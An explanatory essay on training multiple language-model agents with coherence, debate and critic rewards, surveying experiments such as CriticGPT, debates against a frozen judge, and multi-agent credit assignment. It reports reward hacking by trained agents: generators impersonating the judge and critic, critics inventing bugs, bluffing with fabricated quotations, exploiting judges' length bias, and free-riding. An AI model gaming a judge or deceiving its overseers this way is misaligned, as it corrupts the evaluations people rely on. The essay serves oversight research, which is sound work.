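Philosophers have debated when coherence deserves trust. *Coherentism* is the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together with other beliefs, without needing a foundation of beliefs that are certain. According to the *isolation objection*, coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it cannot by itself show that any of them match the world. A related objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, an equally coherent one may contradict it. For example, a novelist can write two consistent accounts of the same murder with different culprits.

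Coherentists often reply with the example of witnesses. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story is probably true, because they would be very unlikely to all invent the same falsehood. The argument applies only if the witnesses are in fact independent.

In the matching game, each agent is right 70% of the time. If the agents answer independently and their answers match, the shared answer is right with probability 0.845. If the second agent always copies the first, their answers always match, but the shared answer is right with probability 0.7, the same as the first agent's answer alone.

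Partial copying gives results in between.

| How often the second agent copies the first | How often their answers match | Chance that a matching answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58% | 84.5% |
| 25% of the time | 68.5% | 79.2% |
| 50% of the time | 79% | 75.3% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

Training agents together on coherence moves them toward the lower rows of this table, because copying produces more matches and so earns more reward. Each agent is right 70% of the time in every row, so a developer who tracked only average accuracy would see no change while the agents' agreement lost its value as evidence. This effect follows from the incentives, but neither DebateGPT nor ICM tested it.

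Under the standard definitions, agreement between independent witnesses supports a claim only if their individual reports have some credibility. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson showed this in response to BonJour, who claimed that such agreement could justify belief even if no single report had any credibility. If each report alone leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, and the reports are independent once we know whether the claim is true, then any number of matching reports also leaves it unchanged. In the matching game, if two agents are each right 50% of the time, their agreement doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. If each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen on a question with a tempting wrong answer, their matching answers are right 31% of the time.

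Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no informative measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the reports are independent and individually credible. Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of sets in which the first is more probable at one level of witness reliability and the second is more probable at another. A measure based only on the reports' content has to rank the two sets the same way at both levels, so it will be wrong at one of them.

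In a simple example of this kind of reversal, two witnesses independently make the same claim. Each witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or guesses and makes the claim with a probability equal to the claim's prior probability.

| Prior probability of the claim | Shogenji's coherence score | Chance it is true if 10% of witnesses are reliable | Chance it is true if 50% are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
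| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 33% | 93% |

Agreement on the less likely claim is more coherent by this measure. It is also slightly more likely to be true when half the witnesses are reliable, but much less likely when few are. A developer cannot tell from the score alone which situation applies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several replies from defenders of coherence. Some dispute the definition of independence or argue that the proofs hold too little constant between the sets they compare. Others accept the proofs but point out that coherence can still be a useful guide. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence usually came with higher probability, for almost all the established measures of coherence. This is a good reason for a person to consider coherence when reading a set of reports, but a weaker reason to reward it in training, which does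 not sample cases at random. If the exceptions are easier to produce than sound arguments, models will learn to produce the exceptions.

Incoherence may be a more useful signal than coherence. A contradiction gives the agents a reason to revise something, so a developer could penalise contradictions without rewarding claims that support each other. The agents would then get no extra reward for paraphrasing a claim. They could still avoid the penalty by saying little, so the developer would also need to reward progress on the question.

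### Tying coherence to observations

Most coherentists answer the isolation objection by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. In the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory, for example, statements that describe observations have some acceptability of their own, and other statements gain acceptability by fitting with them. A developer can do something similar by adding to the discussion facts that the agents cannot change.

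In the bridge example, suppose the developer adds two measurements that support each other. Each also has support from four of the first group's six claims. That group now has 21 supporting pairs out of 28, or 75%. The group that repeats "the bridge is safe" gets no support from the measurements, so its score falls to 16 out of 28, or 57%, and the better discussion scores higher. But the second group can retake the lead by adding more paraphrases. With 13, it has 79 supporting pairs out of 105, which is just over 75%. The measurements therefore need a fixed share of the score, so that agents can't reduce their weight by adding claims.

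DebateGPT's training included neutral facts of this kind, which belonged to no party. Bricman and colleagues described them as windows onto the world, but the system generated them before each debate instead of taking them from observations, and ArgRank gave them no special weight.

A pretrained language model can also connect coherence to the world, because it has learned from a large amount of text about it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument and defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together. In its example, a model is asked which sauce people use on burgers and on chips. For burgers, mayonnaise has a probability of 30% and mustard 35%. For chips, mayonnaise has 30% and ketchup 35%. But people who choose mayonnaise for one also choose it for the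 other, so mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips has 17.5%. Coherence can therefore favor an answer that is not the most common one for either question, which a majority vote on each question cannot do. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the model's probabilities reflect the world.

Qiu and colleagues make that condition precise. They study methods that combine some labelled examples with a penalty for sets of answers that are improbable under a chosen model. They prove that a lower bound on these methods' worst-case accuracy is highest when the model is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, but caution that the best lower bound does not imply the best results in practice. They also treat two-sided debate as a special case, in which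 each side keeps rewriting its argument in response to the other's. Under their assumptions, this process comes to favour pairs of arguments that are probable together. The result should reassure a developer only if the model's estimates of which claims are probable together are sound.

The researchers had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, then scored them with a small model of 0.6 billion parameters. The model assigned higher probability to the misleading solutions than to the honest ones. But the honest solutions scored higher on how much more probable they became when read together. GPT-5 was not trained against this score, so the test does not show whether the honest solutions would keep their advantage under such training.

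In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly answered 100 maths problems, using its own answers to other problems as examples, with no change to its weights. In the best configuration, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. But in preliminary runs that relied only on the latest answers, the process was unstable and sometimes collapsed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it had drifted towards answers that were highly coherent but often wrong. They reduced the problem by sampling half of each new set of answers from the model's initial distribution, which they compare to a KL penalty.

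The scorer's weights should stay fixed during discussion training, for the same reason that recorded votes are safer than fresh ones. Even with a fixed scorer and accurate observations, some errors will go undetected. For example, two incompatible explanations of a bridge failure may fit every available measurement, and a coherence reward will favour whichever one the agents find easier to elaborate.

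## Rewarding criticism: opposed critics and empty objections

When agents share a reward for agreement or coherence, an agent that points out a mistake can lower its own reward as well as the others'. A developer can change this by giving two agents opposed rewards, as Kenton and colleagues did with their generator and critic. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r, so the two agents cannot both gain by leaving an error unchallenged.

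Suppose the judge accepts a particular wrong solution 80% of the time when nobody objects, but only 30% of the time after reading a clear explanation of the error. A critic that stays silent earns an average reward of 0.2, and one that explains the error earns 0.7.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having them debate each other. Two agents state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

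One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose an agent claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them all, but can require the agent to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, either the two figures don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong figure, and the agent divides that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

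Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play in a debate, a judge limited to fast computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class including many problems that would take far too long to solve directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses debaters with limited computing time. The first player's reward is the probability that the judge accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. In the paper's protocols, the player arguing for the correct answer can earn more even with this limit.

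These results assume that the judge makes the final check correctly. A language model acting as judge may instead respond to a confident tone or a long list of complaints. Opposed rewards stop the agents from gaining together from the judge's mistakes, but each agent still gains from mistakes in its own favour. Irving and colleagues therefore treated their central claim as something to test in each setting.

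### A shared reward for critical engagement

A developer might instead reward both agents when their discussion contains serious criticism, but this would probably produce empty objections. Suppose each agent earns 1 if the discussion contains an objection and a reply, and another 1 if the judge accepts the final solution. With the wrong solution from the earlier example, the critic could ask whether the generator has considered unusual cases, and the generator could thank it and add a sentence. The judge would still accept the solution 80% of the time, so each agent would earn 1.8 on average. If the critic explained the real error and the generator could not repair it, the judge would accept the solution only 30% of the time, and each agent would earn 1.3 on average.

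This is a prediction from the incentives, not an experimental result. It is plausible because the paired agents that Luo and colleagues describe drifted into approving each other's work even without a training update. With opposed rewards, a critic gets no extra reward for a token objection that leaves the judge's verdict unchanged.

Opposed rewards work only if both agents try to win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They instead start with models that do not collude, and expect training to discourage collusion because either agent could get a higher reward by refusing to cooperate with the other.

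### Critics that invented bugs

In earlier work, critics trained without an opponent had already learned to make false objections. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded their changes, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on the reward model.

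The inserted bugs served a similar purpose to anchor questions, because the contractors knew about at least one real problem in each program. When they rated critiques of unaltered code, they agreed less with one another, and training on those ratings produced worse critics.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

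McAleese and colleagues therefore added a way to adjust the balance. Their system generated many critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of passages criticised.

With a larger modifier, the critic tends to find more bugs but also raise more false alarms. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and included fewer invented ones, because they often deleted the model's comments.

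In automated training, no contractor deletes false objections before they affect the reward. The opposed critic also has less reason to avoid them. OpenAI told its raters to prefer accurate critiques without nitpicks, whereas a critic whose reward is 1 − r scores higher with any objection that makes the judge reject the solution.

### Debate against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out maths problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake the older one supervising it.

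They compared several forms of training on competition-style problems. In the baseline, the judge read only the generator's solution. In the main debate, the critic replied to the solution before the judge voted. In a longer version, the generator also wrote a rebuttal. They also trained a generator on the true answers to estimate the best result a more accurate judge could produce. The agents reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only their visible messages.

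To train a turn, the algorithm generated the earlier turns once, then sampled several versions of that turn and continued each to a verdict. It could therefore compare different critiques of the same solution. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further they went over it.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
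| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers, an improvement of only 2.1 percentage points. The estimates pool three baseline runs and four debate runs, with a single run on true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

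They consider the later part of training more important. The baseline's accuracy fell after its peak, while debate's stayed close to its highest level. The judge's verdicts also remained a good guide to correctness for much longer under debate. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is valuable even if that peak is only slightly higher than the baseline's.

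However, besides having a critic, debate used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Slower training could account for some of the delay in gaming, but it explains the higher peak less easily. Tests between earlier and later checkpoints also suggest that both roles had largely stopped improving after about 40% of the run.

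### What the generator and critic learned

Without a critic, the generator learned to write as though others had already approved its solution. It inserted comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained impersonation, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge checked less of the mathematics, and its responses shrank from around 3,000 words to 500.

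In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question asks how many orders are possible for the typing left after lunch. The generator counted which of letters 1 to 7 might remain, got 2⁷ = 128, and assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The correct count is 704. The generator followed its solution with imaginary reactions from the critic and the judge, including "Easy win", and the judge accepted the answer.

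With a critic, the generator stopped most of these behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims. In one debate, the generator found a lower bound for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could equal it. The critic objected that no permitted values reached the bound. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution.

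The critic also learned to raise empty objections, such as that a problem did not specify real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. A prompt that told it to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instruction.

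Training also overrode instructions that Kenton and colleagues gave the generator to answer wrongly and hide the error. Its accuracy started much lower than with the ordinary prompt but reached about the same peak. They regard this as a fairly mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. They discard the critic after training and use only the generator's first answer, so for their purpose a false objection is acceptable if it helps train an accurate generator. But a developer who plans to use the critic, or to show people the whole discussion, also needs the objections to be sound. Because the generator and critic shared weights in this experiment, the developer should check whether the critic's tendency to make unsound objections carries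 over to other tasks.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's success to the judge's bias towards long answers, and expect debate training to produce judge-hacking unless the developer restricts the players.

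The limits prevented this collapse but did not remove the behaviour. With a 150-word limit, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although the generator's accuracy stayed stable. A tight limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle error.

The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. This favours unusually clear solutions, but even a correct solution may lose to an objection the generator had no chance to answer.

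The problem got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the question. When the critic was right, it had usually caught a copying mistake.

With this judge, debate with a rebuttal worked best, followed by debate without one and then the baseline. The rebuttal brought accuracy close to the level reached with the ordinary judge in the shorter debate. The generator also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic, so the debate was no more civil. With the ordinary judge, the extra turn showed no benefit in preliminary runs.

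### What did not work

Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without adding a critic. They showed it two solutions and asked for the better one, since comparison might expose a bad solution. But the generator gamed this reward faster than in the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. They also required the generator to write short, numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the generator's reasoning.

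In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws and debates with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, obtained a different result by selecting outputs instead of updating weights. It generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used weaker models as judges. It then simulated stronger optimisation by choosing the solutions the judge favoured and the most damaging critiques.

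On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate and lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this. But choosing the most damaging critique from ten made no significant difference to accuracy on the programming, logic or formal-proof problems. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming and logic problems but lowered it on the proofs.

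Both results may be right. Selection works on one question at a time, while reinforcement learning can find a trick that fools the judge on all questions, and an untrained critic cannot adapt to that trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this difference. Its main comparison also covered only 28 questions.

Kenton and colleagues found further evidence that such tricks generalise. When they trained on only 20% of the problems, reward gains from the judge carried over to new problems better than reward gains from the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A persuasive habit can therefore spread through training, as the default answer does under majority voting.

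### Better solutions and worse criticism

Another team ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, as the generator and critic. The team used the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, and the team repeated the runs with the Qwen model as judge. In the longer debate, the critic replied to the solution, the generator rebutted the criticism, and the critic replied again.

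The generator's accuracy improved in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy under debate was between that of training without a critic and that of training on true answers, as the team had hoped. With the Qwen judge, all the methods reached similar accuracy. These results come from one random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy declined in the same way, but more slowly.

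The critic learned to call every solution incomplete and inadequate, in strong and repetitive language. These critiques are spurious because their wording does not depend on whether the solution contains an error. In the longer debate, the critic also learned to say at first that a solution appeared correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the generator could not reply.

Solutions can improve despite these bad verdicts because the update depends on how rewards differ within a group. The team subtracted each group's average reward before updating the model.

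| Stage of training | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 30% | +0.30 |
| After the critic becomes harsh | 30% | 5% | +0.125 |
| When the critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the second row, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but the generator still earns more by being correct. The signal disappears only when the critic wins regardless of the solution. This may help explain why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits, though neither team tested it directly.

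### Why the two experiments look so different

Kenton and colleagues report that debate reduces reward hacking, while the Qwen experiment found reward hacking that grew worse. Several differences could have contributed.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The generator had considerable room to improve | The generator could already solve most of them |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoning at length | Llama 3.1 8B |
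| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last word in the longer debate | Generator | Critic |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable much longer than without a critic | Became much less reliable |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They think the Qwen model had so little left to learn that the other team had to weaken it by limiting its private reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few true objections to make, so it has to win some other way.

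The experiments' results agree more than their headline claims do. Kenton and colleagues also saw critics exploit the judge when critiques were long or the judge was weak. They claim that restricted debate reduced hacking relative to a generator trained alone, which gamed the judge severely, whereas the Qwen team looked at how its judge's accuracy changed during debate. No experiment has changed the word limit, judge and problem difficulty one at a time across the two set-ups, so it is unclear which mattered most.

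Research on untrained debates supports the idea that the judge matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with critics that could agree with a solution as well as oppose it. In three pairs, criticism improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right ones about as often as before.

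In the other two pairs, which both worked on programming problems, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judge also checked the code much less often once it had a critique to read, and took the critic's opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend checking, before using debate, whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic tells it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and even if a pair passes both checks before training, the judge may still be swayed by a critic trained against it.

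### Making false objections unprofitable

The Qwen team suggested a large penalty when the generator can show that an objection is spurious. To see how large it must be, suppose an objection to a correct solution persuades the judge with probability 0.3, and a check exposes it as spurious with probability 0.5. The critic earns 1 for persuading the judge, loses p if the check exposes the objection, and earns nothing if it concedes. Its average reward for objecting is

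0.3 − 0.5p.

Objecting pays until the penalty exceeds 0.6. More generally, the penalty has to exceed the chance of success divided by the chance of exposure.

| Chance that a false objection succeeds | Chance of exposure | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |

The second row shows why a penalty that works at the start of training may stop working later. The necessary penalty rises as the critic becomes more persuasive and its bluffs become harder to detect, so the developer needs to measure both probabilities again during training.

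A larger penalty can also discourage true objections. Suppose a solution contains a subtle error. A true objection persuades the judge only 20% of the time, and the check wrongly marks it as spurious 40% of the time. With a penalty of 0.6, which is just enough to deter false objections, the critic loses 0.04 on average by raising the true one.

For clearer errors, the penalty mainly changes how confident the critic must be before it objects. Suppose a true objection succeeds 70% of the time and the check wrongly marks it as spurious 20% of the time. With a penalty of 1, a true objection earns 0.5 on average and a false one loses 0.2, so the critic should object if it thinks the solution has more than about a 29% chance of being wrong. With a penalty of 0.6, objecting to a correct solution loses nothing on average, so the critic has no reason to hold back even when an error is very unlikely.

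The check must be hard to game. If the generator could trigger the penalty by persuading the same judge that an objection was spurious, it would have an incentive to dismiss every objection that way. Anchor questions provide a more independent check. If they make up 10% of the questions and the critic cannot recognise them, an objection to a correct answer has a 10% chance of being caught, which requires the penalty of 3 in the last row. But an answer key does not verify the reasoning, and a critic that finds a real gap in the argument for a correct answer should not receive the same penalty as one that invents an error.

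The Qwen team also suggested simultaneous final statements. Neither agent would see the other's last message before writing its own, so the critic could not change its attack after reading the rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used simultaneous turns throughout, so each debater saw only its opponent's earlier speeches. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

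That result is encouraging, but it came from a different task, in which debaters defended assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. It also did not isolate the effect of speaking simultaneously. Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of speaking last, but they do not penalize false objections. In a debate about a proposed solution, the critic would still read the solution first and could still make a false objection in its final statement.

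### Paying for accurate verdicts

The most direct fix is to stop rewarding the critic for every rejection. If the developer has answer keys, they can instead reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict. The critic should then support correct solutions and oppose wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues tried two versions of this with a frozen generator. In one, the critic earned a reward for accurately classifying each solution as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other, it earned a reward only if it convinced the frozen judge of the correct verdict, and its reward rose slowly.

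The critic could therefore recognise many correct solutions, but had trouble using that ability to persuade the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or it may have changed its first verdict so rarely that good and bad explanations earned almost the same reward. The result is discouraging for ordinary debate too, because it suggests that exploiting a judge's weaknesses can be easier to learn than correcting its mistakes. A developer could also train the judge on questions with known answers, as Anthropic described in a 2023 update on its debate research.

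*MADA-RL* (2026) avoids persuasion by having the critic give its own answer. The critic sees the generators' answers, and its advantage is its reward minus twice the generators' average accuracy on that question. The factor of two matches the scale of the reward for a correct answer. If the generators are right 25% of the time, the critic's advantage is about +1.5 when it is correct and −0.5 when it is wrong. If the generators are always right, these values fall to about 0 and −2.

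The critic therefore earns the most reward when it answers correctly and the generators do not, and a harsh objection earns nothing without a correct answer. However, the reward requires an answer key and does not directly measure whether the critic's explanation would help anyone else.

Another option is to reward a second agent for stating accurate probabilities. In prover–estimator debate, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to examine further, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about. The estimator earns more for accurate probabilities than for doubting everything. Theorists designed this game to handle arguments that hide an error in a part too difficult for an opponent to refute.

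In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play the prover-estimator game, using questions about long passages and stronger models to check the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's policy barely changed. Many of the smaller claims had little connection to the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into degenerate strategies, but the prover changed so little that there is little evidence it learned to game the reward. The experiment mainly shows that a reward that favours accurate judgement in theory can still give models too weak a signal to learn from.

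## Dividing one reward among several agents

Agents that work together on one answer usually share a score, whereas the generator and critic in a debate with opposed rewards each receive their own. If one agent solves the problem and the other restates the solution, both receive the full reward, and the update reinforces both agents' messages equally.

A shared reward still favours useful messages on average, but the difference can be hard to detect. Suppose an agent answers correctly 80% of the time when its partner sends an empty message and 90% of the time when the partner sends a useful one. The partner's average reward is then 0.8 for empty messages and 0.9 for useful ones. Since each discussion earns either 1 or 0, it would take about 100 discussions of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and a GRPO group often contains only 8 or 16. If the first agent needs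 no help, the difference is zero and the reward does nothing to discourage free-riding.

### An agent that stopped contributing

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found free-riding in ReMA, a method that trains two agents to take turns on maths problems. A planning agent decides what to do next, and a reasoning agent carries it out. The agents share weights and differ only in their prompts. The final answer earns a single reward, and ReMA gives every turn the resulting advantage.

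In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planning agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply. The planning agent then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent answered 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each message mattered by blocking the model's attention to it and comparing the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. A small difference means the message had little effect on what followed. This measure can understate an agent's value, because a reply that confirms a good plan may change little even if the agent would have objected to a bad one.

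Before training, both agents had a substantial effect. During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planning agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. The difference is three problems, which is better evidence that training failed to help than that it did harm. Prompting the reasoning agent never to give trivial replies, and the planning agent to leave the calculation to its partner, raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

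### Why averaging over turns can favour short exchanges

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a detail of the training formula. ReMA divides each exchange's update by its number of turns, T, to keep long exchanges from dominating. The contribution of turn t is therefore

g_t = Z_t / T,

where Z_t is the contribution it would have made without the division. Suppose two exchanges begin in the same way and earn the same final reward, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. Each turn carries a weight of 1/2 in the short exchange and 1/4 in the long one. Their theorem states that a turn in the short exchange has the larger effect on the model unless Z_t in the long exchange is larger by at least the ratio of the lengths, which here is two.

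They conclude that training favours exchanges with fewer turns. In the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank or copied replies were shorter than the others, so a preference for short exchanges would also favour free-riding.

However, the theorem concerns only the size of an update, not its direction. If both exchanges have an advantage of −1, the update pushes the short one down with a weight of 1/2 per turn and the long one with only 1/4. Zhang and colleagues' formula therefore penalises the short exchange more in this case, although they write that it is penalised less. Advantages in a GRPO group average zero, so if short and long exchanges are right equally often, the stronger upward and downward pushes on short exchanges cancel on average.

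A bias does appear when length is related to correctness. Suppose a style of discussion is right half the time, with an advantage of +1 when right and −1 when wrong. If it takes two turns when right and four when wrong, its average push per turn is

½ × ½ − ½ × ¼ = +0.125,

although it is no more accurate than average. A style that takes four turns when right, because the agents check their work, and two when wrong gets −0.125. The division can therefore discourage checking, but the number of turns alone does not show how much of ReMA's free-riding it caused.

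### Repairing the reward

Zhang and colleagues made three changes. They removed the division by the number of turns, and they added a reward for influence:

influence = log P(next message | full history) − log P(next message | history without this message)

They averaged this score over messages with nearly the same meaning in different discussions, so that it depended less on one wording or one continuation. (Their published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reward messages with less influence. This is presumably a misprint.)

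The third change let the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earned +1 if discarding those replies made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it had the opposite effect. The model rarely restarted without prompting, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted bad reasoning followed by a restart. The influence and restart terms each had a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the outcome.

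The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of maths problems, in per cent, for three sizes of Qwen model.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, prompted only | 30.6 | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 42.6 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One agent, GRPO | 45.7 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, repaired method | 48.1 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Two agents trained with ReMA did worse than one agent trained alone, but with the repaired method they did better than the single agent at every model size. The repaired method was also more stable. ReMA's reward on the 7B model fell to zero after about 150 steps, while the repaired method kept improving.

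Zhang and colleagues then removed each change in turn from the 7B version.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by turns restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restart reward | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Removing the influence reward lowered accuracy the most, or tied for the most, on every test. The drop on AIME, from 20.0% to 13.3%, is only two of 30 problems, but accuracy fell on every test. Both agents' influence also rose during training with the full method. This is weaker evidence of real collaboration than the accuracy figures, because the method rewarded influence directly.

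When Zhang and colleagues graded each turn separately by adding scores from a model trained to judge individual reasoning steps, training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

### Paying for the difference a message makes

*Counterfactual credit* rewards an agent for the difference its contribution makes to the outcome. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, applied it to a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads the reasoning and answers. They also had the Solver answer alone for comparison. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker's reward is +1 when only the joint answer is right, −1 when only the Solver's solo answer is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The Thinker therefore gets no reward for repeating what the Solver would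 have worked out alone.

On average, this gives the same incentive as a shared reward. In the earlier example, a useful message now earns 0.1 and an empty one earns 0, so the difference is still 0.1. Li and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting the reward for the Solver's separate answer leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that answer does not depend on the Thinker's message. The only possible benefit is less noise, and that requires the Solver's own result to predict the pair's result well enough. GRPO already subtracts the average reward for the question, which leaves less noise to remove.

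The results were mixed. With GRPO, counterfactual credit beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and several maths tests. It raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points. But on AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, it lowered one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 45.0%. It also required extra computation for the Solver's separate answers.

Li and colleagues also let the agents grade themselves and each other. Each agent's base reward was +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the grades could change it by at most 0.2, so two agents could not praise each other enough for a wrong answer to get a higher reward than a right one. But when every answer in a group is right, the base rewards cancel and discussions differ in reward only through the grades. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies those differences.

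*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out another drawback of removing an agent altogether. The next agent receives an empty message, which it would never see in a normal discussion, so the comparison partly measures how well that agent handles empty messages. The resulting error is the same for every message the removed agent might have sent, so it doesn't change which of those messages looks best, but it does distort comparisons between agents.

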